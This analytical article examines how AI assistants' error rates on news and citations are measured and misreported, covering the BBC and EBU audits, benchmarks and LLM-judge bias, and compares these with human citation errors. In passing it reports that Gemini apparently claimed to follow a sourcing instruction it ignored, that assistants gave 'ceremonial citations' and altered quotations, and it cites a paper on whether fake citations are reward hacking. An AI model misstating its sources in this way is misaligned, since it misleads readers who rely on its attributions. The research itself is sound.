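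The 60 percent figure describes products from February 2025, when Grok 3 was still in beta. The Tow Center ran each excerpt only once per tool and warned that a second run would probably give different answers. As of late 2026, it doesn't seem to have repeated the test, so there is no current figure.

Another objection is that the test has no human comparison. This is a weak criticism of the test itself, because a person with a search engine would presumably have found nearly every article. It is a much stronger criticism of using the 60 percent figure to argue that AI can't be trusted with citations in general, since human authors also make citation errors.

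### The BBC and EBU studies

The BBC's questions were closer to what people ask. In December 2024 it put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asked them to use BBC sources where possible, and rated 362 answers. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) lists the main results, which have three different denominators:

- 51 percent of all answers had significant issues of some kind.
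- 19 percent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.
- 13 percent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or weren't in the article.

The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of the four assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences.

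In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 of these answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. For factual accuracy, "some issues" meant minor errors that wouldn't materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant errors that could.

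Forty-five percent of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind. Thirty-one percent had significant sourcing issues, and 20 percent had significant accuracy issues, which include misquotations. The last column of this table uses a separate figure for factual accuracy, taken from the raw counts in the appendix.

| Assistant | Any significant issue (%) | Sourcing (%) | Context (%) | Factual accuracy (%) |
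|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 23 | 18 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 10 | 16 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 13 | 14 |
| All four | 45 | 31 | 14 | 17 |

Gemini had by far the worst overall score but the lowest rate of serious factual errors. Its main problem was sourcing, as 42 percent of its answers had no link to any specific page, which counted as a significant issue even if everything in the answer was true. Across all four assistants, 31 percent of answers had significant sourcing issues and 45 percent had a significant issue of any kind. Without Gemini, those rates fall to 18 percent and about 34 percent.

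The journalists found no factual problem in 50 percent of answers, minor errors in 31 percent and serious ones in 17 percent. They couldn't decide on the rest.

### What the journalists counted as a sourcing problem

Evaluators judged whether the sources an assistant gave supported the claims in its answer, and they found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers. That is close to Wu and colleagues' figure for GPT-4o's unsupported statements, but it is a share of answers and includes answers with no links. An answer with one small unsupported detail could be left out of the 31 percent, because only problems with a material effect counted as significant.

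Many of the failures resemble ones found on Wikipedia. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports, but many of the numbers were in neither of the sources it cited. The Finnish broadcaster Yle calls such references "ceremonial citations", because they make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, 12 percent had significant issues with quotation accuracy. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity reworded a union leader's statement and kept the quotation marks. It also quoted the union and the city council in words that don't appear in the articles it cited.

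Assistants also relied on Wikipedia itself. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers, and 58 percent were Wikipedia pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a separate audit that tested six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, five of which don't publish in English. English Wikipedia was still the most-cited source overall.

### How far to trust the EBU figures

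The questions weren't designed to cause errors, and most people probably use the free versions with default settings. However, the broadcasters began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and few ordinary users do that.

This instruction may have made Gemini look worse. In 54 percent of its answers, Gemini made a claim about its sources that was wrong or that nobody could check, often by writing "according to" the broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of its answers. The EBU suspects that Gemini claimed to follow the instruction without actually doing so. If so, the rate would be lower for people who ask their question without the instruction.

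The results also varied by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Most encyclopedic facts are more like the World Cup question, so the same assistants would probably have gone wrong less often on them than they did in the study.

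Outdated information was one of the most common factual problems. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as the pope in some answers, and Copilot did so while giving the date of his death. An assistant with search access can still make this error if it doesn't search. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* explains that a model may wrongly classify a question as answerable from its training data.

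The journalists work for organisations with a stake in the result. The EBU wants AI companies to give publishers more control over their content and wants regulators to act, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media companies suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevented bias against a particular company, but not against AI answers in general. A second check helps more, because each broadcaster's project team had to confirm that the evidence supported every significant issue. The teams weren't asked to look for serious errors that the first journalist had missed, so this check was more likely to lower the rates than raise them.

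The published method includes no figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. This matters more for "sufficient context", on which editors can reasonably differ, than for a wrong date. Nobody rated the broadcasters' own articles on the same form either, so it's unclear how the 45 percent compares with the rate for ordinary news stories.

### From "significant issues" to "factual errors"

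In the BBC study, 51 percent of the assistants' answers had significant issues of some kind, including missing context and opinion presented as fact. Techdirt's *Tow Center Study Again Shows “AI” Sucks At Conveying Accurate News* wrongly reports that the assistants "introduced factual errors a whopping 51 percent of the time". The EBU's later comparison puts the share of answers in the BBC study with significant accuracy issues at 31 percent.

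Techdirt's next sentence gives the 19 percent figure for factual errors, so a careful reader could spot the contradiction. But that sentence also wrongly describes both the 19 and the 13 percent as shares of responses. The 19 percent is a share of the answers that cited the BBC, and the 13 percent is a share of quotations.

According to Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025), 91 percent of the answers the BBC reviewed had at least some inaccuracy, bias or misrepresentation. Tech.co's *Study* (2025) overstates the assistants' accuracy when it tells readers to expect "wholly accurate information" from one prompt in two, because it treats every answer outside the 51 percent as flawless.

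More than a year later, in June 2026, *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still used the BBC's figure, saying that more than half of the answers contained "significant errors". This wording is milder than Techdirt's, and the article dates the study to 2025, but it doesn't mention that a second round had already found a lower rate.

The EBU's 45 percent has also been misreported. Tsimitakis (2025), in *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds*, gives it as the share of answers with accuracy issues and describes the 20 percent as "completely unreliable", which isn't a category in the study. The article also gives the number of languages as four instead of 14.

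The headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* has the same problem, since it refers to the 45 percent. It is roughly true by coincidence, because 48 percent of the answers contained at least one factual error, counting minor ones.

### What had changed by late 2026

The best evidence of improvement comes from the BBC, which took part in both rounds. Among the AI answers it reviewed, the share with a significant issue fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent about six months later. The share with accuracy issues fell from 31 to 25 percent, but the BBC's second round had only 237 answers, so that drop could be due to chance. Gemini's rate of accuracy issues fell from 46 to 25 percent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve.

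Differences between the rounds could have affected the comparison in either direction. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which may hide some of the progress. But it had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer of them were about developing stories.

Neither the BBC nor the EBU seems to have published another round in 2026. Other organisations ran their own tests, and several of their figures are close to 30 percent.

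NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asks chatbots about false claims that are spreading online and counts how often the chatbots repeat them. In August 2025 the average rate was about 35 percent, according to Euronews (2025), with individual rates ranging from 10 percent for Claude to 57 percent for Inflection's Pi. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an average of more than 28 percent for January 2026. Each round uses different false claims, and the January round had only ten, so the change is weak evidence of progress. The rate is also a poor guide to ordinary answers, because every question concerned a false claim.

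In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard used 30 questions to test how chatbots handled false stories from China, Iran and Russia. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

For its news benchmark, NewsBench, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30 percent of all answers contained at least one factual error. Because this figure counts any wrong date or number, it is more comparable to the EBU's 48 percent than to the EBU's 20 percent for accuracy. The gap between 48 and 30 percent might reflect better models. It might also reflect the judges, since the EBU used journalists and Forum AI used model judges that agreed with its experts 86 percent of the time.

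*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports Forum AI's findings that nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error and 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Readers could easily mistake the 90 percent for a rate of factual errors, as happened with the BBC's 51 percent.

In a test published in August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims, once before it had published a fact check and again afterwards. It lists the mistakes but gives no overall error rate, so the results show what kinds of error still happen but not how often. Most of the listed mistakes involve pictures and videos. Grok, for instance, accepted an AI-generated video of a small boat crossing the English Channel as real.

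The list of mistakes is much shorter for the second round, probably because the models could find the published fact checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro still dated footage of a September 2025 march to May 2026, and Grok still treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the free version of Gemini was already using in the EBU study, so not all of these errors reflect the state of the technology in August 2026.

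Full Fact has since begun a benchmark in which it asks models the same questions every day, which addresses the Tow Center's worry about relying on a single run. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions over ten weeks and reports mixed results. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But models repeatedly gave outdated figures and presented rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

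## Turning the checks into one percentage

The news audits graded whole answers, while most benchmarks grade single statements, citations or references. This choice alone can change an error rate from 30 percent to 83 percent. A small sample or an unreliable judge can shift the result by another ten percentage points or more.

### One article, six scores

Suppose a model writes an article on the lighthouse at Skarrow Point, and an evaluator checks all of it without making a mistake. The article has 100 statements. Ninety have a citation, and the cited source supports 60 of those. Independent evidence shows that 92 of the 100 are true. The article lists 20 references, one of them fabricated, and it includes 84 of the 300 facts in a human-written article.

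| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support rate, cited statements | 60 / 90 | 67% |
| Support rate, all statements | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Share of statements that are true | 92 / 100 | 92% |
| Fabrication rate | 1 / 20 | 5% |
| Coverage | 84 / 300 | 28% |
| Pass or fail, if one unsupported statement fails the article | 40 unsupported | Fail |

All six results are correct, so a critic could say that 40 percent of the article is unsupported, and a defender could say that only 8 percent is false. Because only eight statements are false, at least 32 of the 40 unsupported ones are true, though a reader couldn't confirm them from the footnotes.

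Some scores out of 100 are calculated by deducting points, so they aren't percentages of statements. *LiveResearchBench*, by Wang, Ming and colleagues, starts a report at 100 points for attaching citations to its claims and deducts ten points for roughly every two claims without one. If its judges flagged all ten uncited statements in the lighthouse article, the article would score 50, even though 90 percent of its statements have a citation. An article with 1,000 statements, ten of them uncited, would also score 50.

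### From bad statements to bad answers

Suppose each statement is unsupported with probability *p*, independently of the others. A response of *n* statements is then fully supported with probability (1 − *p*)^*n* and contains at least one unsupported statement with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the latter is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent.

| Unsupported statements (%) | Failed responses, 5 statements each (%) | Failed responses, 20 statements each (%) |
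|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 64 |
| 10 | 41 | 88 |
| 30 | 83 | 99.9 |

The formula also works backwards. If 45 percent of ten-statement answers contain an error, the error rate per statement is only about 6 percent.

Errors are rarely independent, though. A model that misreads one page may get several statements wrong in the same response. In a set of 100 responses with five statements each, 150 of the 500 statements might be unsupported. If one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response, independent errors would fail about 83 percent of responses. Clustering lowers that figure, to as little as 30 percent if the 150 statements completely fill 30 responses. If they are spread as evenly as possible, every response fails.

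In SourceCheckup, about 30 percent of GPT-4o's statements had errors, but only about half of its responses did, so the errors look clustered within certain responses. If errors were independent, these rates would be possible only if a typical response had about two statements.

Xu and colleagues found 739 invalid references among the 2.2 million in 56,381 published conference papers, a rate of 0.03 percent. But 1.07 percent of the papers contained at least one, a rate about 30 times as high. If the errors had occurred independently, about 1.3 percent of papers would have contained one, so the errors cluster slightly.

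### Averaging articles or pooling statements

When a test covers several articles, an evaluator can average the articles' scores or calculate one percentage from all their statements combined. Suppose a short article has 10 statements, 9 of them supported, and a long one has 90 statements, 45 of them supported. Averaging the articles' scores of 90 and 50 percent gives 70 percent. Combining the statements gives 54 supported out of 100, or 54 percent.

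The average is the better guide for someone who will read one article from the model, and the pooled rate is better for someone who will pick a statement at random. A study should at least say which it used. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* reports both kinds of figure. One is the share of all references that exist, and the other gives each claim equal weight, however many references the model attached to it.

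A single percentage for citations can hide the same choice. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark that calculates citation precision for each claim and then averages those scores. If four claims each have one good citation and a fifth has five bad ones, this method gives 80 percent, while pooling the citations gives 4 out of 9, or 44 percent.

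### How far chance can move a figure

The fabrication rate of 5 percent is exact for the lighthouse article but an estimate of how often the model will fabricate references in other articles.

Chelli and colleagues' figure for GPT-4, 34 fabricated references out of 119, is an estimate in this sense. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for a share *s* of *n* independent items:

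- standard error = √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*)
- 95 percent interval = *s* ± 1.96 × standard error

Here *s* is 0.286 and the standard error is 0.041, so the interval runs from about 21 to 37 percent. Chance alone could therefore explain a gap of several points between this result and another study's.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, because it relies on an approximation that needs a large sample. The warning makes little difference for 34 out of 119, because the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is also 21 to 37 percent. But for the lighthouse article's one fabricated reference out of 20, the standard formula gives an impossible range of −5 to 15 percent, while the Wilson interval is 1 to 24 percent.

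These intervals are too narrow if references from the same prompt tend to be alike. A model that knows one topic well and another badly will produce a run of real references and then a run of fakes, so ten references from one prompt provide less information than ten from separate prompts. For groups of *m* items with a within-group correlation of *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*). If the 119 references came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to about 15 to 42 percent. In one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error.

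Xu and colleagues give DeepSeek's fabrication rate as 14.23 percent, plus or minus 1.65 points. Treating its 27,973 references as independent would give a margin of only 0.4 points. They seem to have avoided that assumption, since the published margin fits about 1,700 independent items, roughly the number of usable responses. Even with so many references, the margins are too wide to be sure of the order of GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max, whose rates are between 21 and 24 percent.

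Miller recommends two ways to get a more precise result from the same questions. The first is to compare two models question by question, which removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. The second is to put each question to a model several times. In Miller's worked example, four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains.

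### What an imperfect judge does to the score

A larger sample doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are wrong, and the judge correctly classifies 90 percent of the wrong statements and 90 percent of the right ones. It flags 90 of the 100 wrong statements and 90 of the 900 right ones. It reports an error rate of 18 percent when the true rate is 10 percent, and half of the statements it flags are right.

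The same judge would report an error rate of 10 percent for a text with no errors, and 82 percent for a text in which 90 percent of the statements were wrong. The reported rate is accurate on average only when half of the statements are wrong.

An evaluator who knows how often the judge is right can undo the distortion. Sensitivity is the share of wrong statements that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right statements that it passes. Then:

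- reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)
- true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the correction gives (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.10, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

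A judge that makes one kind of mistake more often than the other can overstate or understate accuracy, depending on the text. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. Such a judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75 percent and understates it when the true figure is above that. If it made mistakes at those rates on every check of the lighthouse article, the measured share of true statements would fall from 92 to 85 percent, and the measured share of supported ones would rise from 60 to 66 percent.

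To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample that the judge has also graded. This adds uncertainty of its own. Let *r* be the rate reported for *n* statements and *t* the corrected rate. Let *a* be the sensitivity, measured on *j* wrong statements, and *b* the specificity, measured on *k* right ones. The standard error of *t* is then approximately:

- √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*j* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*k*) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

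If people had labelled 100 right and 100 wrong statements to test the judge above, the corrected estimate would be 10 percent, with an interval of about 3 to 17 percent. More than four fifths of the variance comes from the sample of right statements, because a small error in specificity affects 900 of the 1,000 statements. Labelling more right statements would therefore narrow the interval much more than labelling more wrong ones. Lee and colleagues propose a way to choose the mix from a small pilot sample.

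The correction is of little use when the judge is poor. If sensitivity and specificity add to 1.1, the formula divides by 0.1, and a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative, PPI++, that avoids this division. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's rates on the whole test and on that sample. Lee and colleagues show that other correction methods can be biased when the labelled sample and the test contain different mixes of right and wrong answers.

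Their method assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction, acknowledges this limit. In that study, GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With those rates, if it classified 10 percent of pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be about 8 percent. The study also calculated its intervals by resampling whole papers, which accounts for correlation between pairs from the same paper.

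### Judges that check whether a reference exists

Xu and colleagues tested their 13 models as judges as well as writers. Each model had search on and graded 100 references from published papers, 50 valid and 50 invalid. The models averaged 38 percent, although a judge that always gave the same answer would have scored 50. GPT-5 scored 36 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27. Only Baidu's ERNIE beat 50 percent. It scored 56 by rejecting nearly every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

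On average, the models correctly identified 30 percent of the valid references and 46 percent of the invalid ones. These add up to 76 percent, but Lee and colleagues' correction assumes a total above 100. A model with those rates would label 30 percent of valid references as valid, but also 54 percent of invalid ones, so the share it labeled valid would rise as the references got worse.

The references may have been unusually hard to judge. They came from the audit of published papers, in which people hand-checked the references that a program had failed to match. The 50 valid ones may have come from that group, and the 50 invalid ones had all got past authors and peer reviewers. The test is good evidence that a model's verdict on a doubtful reference isn't enough on its own, but weaker evidence about references in general.

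*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a bigger test, with 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. Shi and colleagues made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real records, for example by paraphrasing a title or adding an author, and collected the other 467 from real manuscripts. Rao and colleagues report that the paper's own checking system was 97 percent accurate on the artificial set and 90 percent on the real-world set. GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 96 percent on the artificial set to 33 percent on the real-world set.

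Shi and colleagues argue that their artificial fakes resemble natural ones, because the detector GPTZero caught 72 percent of both. GPT-5.2's lower F1 on the real-world set suggests that this doesn't hold for other judges. Fakes make up only 14 percent of the real-world set, compared with 41 percent of the artificial one, which lowers F1 even when a judge is equally good on both. But if a judge had 96 percent precision and recall on fakes in the artificial set, this difference would lower its F1 only from 96 to about 90.

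In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), database searches agreed with human labels on only 46 percent of a hand-checked sample, partly because they couldn't tell a fake reference from one that the databases don't cover. A model with web search therefore re-examined the 31,980 references that the searches had rejected or couldn't settle. It didn't re-examine those that the searches had accepted, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't find fakes that the searches had missed. This shortcut had worked on earlier data, but the paper reports that it failed on the new set.

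### Judges that check whether a source supports a statement

The largest comparison between people and a model on this task comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests of search systems. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o grade the same 6,742 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a passage it cites.

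| Verdict | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8 | 46.1 |
| Partial support | 24.5 | 35.9 |
| No support | 34.7 | 18.0 |

Depending on the judge, 35 or 18 percent of the sentences in the same text have no support. The two judges gave the same verdict on 56 percent of pairs.

It isn't clear that the human judges were right. Another person later re-examined 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original judges. In a second set of pairs, people saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and their agreement with it rose from 56 to 72 percent. Seeing the verdict may have helped them notice things, or they may have gone along with it.

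GPT-4o was more lenient than the people, but other models have been too strict as judges. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on 624 claims from one long report. They had altered about 60 percent of the report's cited claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. The models rejected between 86 and nearly 100 percent of the altered claims, depending on the type of change, but they also rejected 18 to 47 percent of the claims that the sources supported.

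Two judges with similar overall scores can have very different biases. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had F1 scores of 67 and 65 percent. The published results imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 82 percent of supported claims and 14 percent of unsupported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 53 and 2 percent. The true support rate was 18 percent, but GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts would have put it at 26 percent and GPT-OSS-120B's at 12. With the same error rates, the 67 percent support rate for the 90 cited statements in the lighthouse article would fall to 59 percent under GPT-5.4-mini and 36 percent under GPT-OSS-120B.

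Leung and colleagues used the same checking program as Onweller and colleagues, so the support rates of 39 to 77 percent for leading research agents may well be too low. The size of the error depends on the judge, and a report full of planted mistakes may not be a good guide to ordinary reports. Six models also produced the reference labels, which a person then reviewed, and people tend to agree more with a verdict they have already seen.

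Hwang and colleagues also found that their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was lenient. It agreed with human graders on whether the citations fully supported a claim for 69 percent of claims, and it agreed with them on 75 percent of individual citations. Agreement was lower at first, when the human graders chose which claims to grade, because the model had often picked different ones.

A judge's verdict also depends on the evidence it receives. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models judged whether cited documents were still in force. With a correct record of which documents had been replaced, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries from the record, the models caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they had only the documents, and they usually mentioned no doubt.

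### What an agreement figure can hide

Most studies validate a judge by having people grade a sample. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) is fairly typical. Three people labelled 200 items for each of five questions, and the judge's kappa against their majority label ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers Chinese legal reports, gives 0.82 for a judge that checks whether citations exist, match what the report claims and apply to the case. These results are good, and much better than those from TREC.

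Raw agreement is easier to misread. A judge that called every statement in the lighthouse article true would agree with a perfect checker 92 percent of the time and find none of the errors. Kappa corrects for this:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *DRBench* (2025), a judge agreed with people on 91.3 percent of 264 items, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.683. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 73 percent agreement.

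Agreement between people and the judge also depends on how people check its scores. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people saw the judge's scores and reasons and marked them "reasonable" 97.5 percent of the time. Accepting a score as reasonable is a much easier standard to meet than independently giving the same score.

*LiveResearchBench* matched human judgment more closely after Wang, Ming and colleagues replaced a single mark out of ten with checklists and lists of specific errors. The single mark agreed with human judgment less than 60 percent of the time, and slides from their conference presentation put the figure for a five-point scale below 50 percent. With the checklists and error lists, agreement ranged from 82 to 100 percent.

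The 100 percent for coverage means that, on all 72 checklist questions, a person chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or both as closest to their own view. The person answered the questions first and then read the models' answers and reasons, so the figure doesn't mean that every verdict matched. For missing citations, the judges flagged 128 problems, and a person accepted 85.9 percent of them as real. That figure measures false alarms but not the problems that the judges missed.

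Simpler questions may also help. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared three judges with 3,695 human-reviewed verdicts, and all three did better when the scale had two levels instead of three. Some of that improvement is automatic, since a two-level scale leaves fewer ways to be wrong.

A judge's mistakes cancel out in the total only when it wrongly accepts about as many claims as it wrongly rejects. Some studies argue that the mistakes hardly affect the total. In *LLMpedia*, the judge agreed with people on 88 to 94 percent of the claims it called supported or unverifiable, and the remaining disagreements largely cancelled out. But this balance depends on how much of the text is true. If a judge's mistakes cancel for a text that is 68 percent true, the same error rates will bias the total for a text that is 30 percent true.

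*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* makes a weaker version of the argument. Its judge agreed with a person on 419 of 521 fields, and substituting the person's labels changed the overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. But if the overall figure covers all of the roughly 25,000 fields in the main test, changing the 102 labels that differed could hardly have moved it by more than 0.4 points, however bad the judge was.

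### The case for model judges

The main argument for using models as judges is that they can grade far more text than people can. Sixteen people took about a month to check the 2,530 published references that Xu and colleagues' program had flagged. At that pace, they would need almost 11 years to check the 332,000 references that models wrote in the same study. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed about 90 minutes to grade three reports in detail. Cheaper model judges can also be good enough. Leung and colleagues tested judges whose prices differed by a factor of 49, and price didn't predict accuracy.

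Human judges are imperfect too. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed on which of two reports was better only 55 percent of the time, with ties allowed as an answer. A model judge can at least apply the same instructions to every system, and other researchers can rerun it if they have the same version.

A consistent judge can also rank systems correctly when its percentages are wrong. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every system, a higher true score always produces a higher reported one. With a judge that is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of statement, a true ten-point gap between two systems is reported as eight points. In the TREC comparison, GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed about many sentences but ranked the 45 submissions similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79.

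Hwang and colleagues found that their judge and the human graders disagreed most about reports from one tool, Elicit. Without those reports, agreement rose from 69 to 75 percent for claims and from 75 to 81 percent for citations.

Rankings are least reliable when systems score close together. *Autorubric* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the same research reports on *ResearcherBench*, and their verdicts matched on 78.5 percent of the individual criteria. The gap between the top two systems, from Google and OpenAI, was statistically significant when Claude was the judge (*p* = 0.003) but not when Gemini was (*p* = 0.219).

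## Citation errors by human authors, before and after language models

Human authors often cite sources that don't support what they wrote, but before language models they rarely cited works that don't exist. Reviews of medical journals found that the rate of misrepresented sources was between 14.5 and 25.4 percent. In 2023, about one biomedical paper in 2,800 contained a fabricated reference. An error rate of 20 or 30 percent for a model can be close to the human rate if the errors are misrepresented sources, or hundreds of times higher if they are fabricated references.

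### Misquotation in medical journals

Medical researchers have measured how often published articles misrepresent their sources since 1985. They select references from the articles and check whether each source supports the claim that cites it. They call a failure a "quotation error", even when the author quoted nothing word for word. Wrong page numbers and misspelled names belong to a separate category. The share of claims without a quotation error is therefore the human counterpart of a support rate.

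Most of these studies distinguish major errors from minor ones. In a major error, the source contradicts the claim, does not support it or is unrelated to it. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, gives the example of a paper cited for the link between alcohol and oesophageal cancer. The paper is about treatment and never mentions causes. A minor error, such as writing "42 patients" where the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients, leaves the meaning largely intact.

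Mogull's review is one of several that combine the results of many such studies. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, found a much higher error rate than Mogull did. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, added 18 studies and found a lower rate than in their 2015 review.

| Review | Studies | All errors (%) | Major (%) | Minor (%) | Mostly a share of |
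|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | 25.4 | 11.9 | 11.5 | References |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | 14.5 | about 9.4 | about 5.1 | Cited claims |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | 16.9 | 8.0 | 7.8 | Cited claims |

The rates differ mainly because some are calculated per reference and others per cited claim. A typical article cites each of its references about 1.6 times, so an article with 50 references makes about 80 cited claims. If 12 of those claims are wrong, dividing by references gives an error rate of 24 percent, and dividing by claims gives 15 percent. Ten of the 15 studies Mogull analyzed had reported only the number of references, so Mogull multiplied it by 1.66 to estimate the number of claims. Mogull also left out secondary citations, which cite a review article for a finding instead of the original paper and occurred at a rate of 10.4 percent.

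The 2025 update also divides by the number of claims. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the 28 studies from 2015, the rate fell from 25.4 to 17.0 percent. The drop to 16.9 percent in the update therefore comes almost entirely from the change in counting, and they found no sign that authors had become more careful between 1984 and 2022.

Baethge and Jergas's adjustment may be too large. In the 22 studies for which they had to estimate the number of claims, the error rate was 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent in the other 24. Undoing the adjustment would raise the 12.7 percent to about 20, close to the rate in the other studies, as one would expect if many of the 22 teams had checked only one claim per reference. The true rate could well be nearer 20 percent than 17, and Baethge and Jergas think their figure is more likely too low than too high.

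Results vary so widely between studies that, by the 2025 review's calculation, a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. Some of this variation is a matter of judgment. In the one study that reported agreement separately for each grade of error, kappa was only 0.26 for minor errors. The rate of major errors, 8 to 12 percent, is probably more reliable.

Mogull's definition best matches a model's support rate. A support check would normally pass a secondary citation, because a review article that repeats a finding supports the sentence that cites it.

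### Errors in Wikipedia

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy counted errors per article, so its result is not a percentage. In 2005 the journal Nature sent experts 50 pairs of science articles, each with one article from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopædia Britannica, without saying which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts listed 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

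In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopædia Britannica demanded that *Nature* retract its 2005 comparison of Britannica and Wikipedia. It complained that some reviewers saw only excerpts and then criticised them for omissions. One reviewer received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids. Some of the texts came from Britannica's yearbook or its student edition. Nobody had checked whether the reviewers' criticisms were right, and one of the errors they listed was the spelling of the Italian town of Crotone, which was correct in Britannica.

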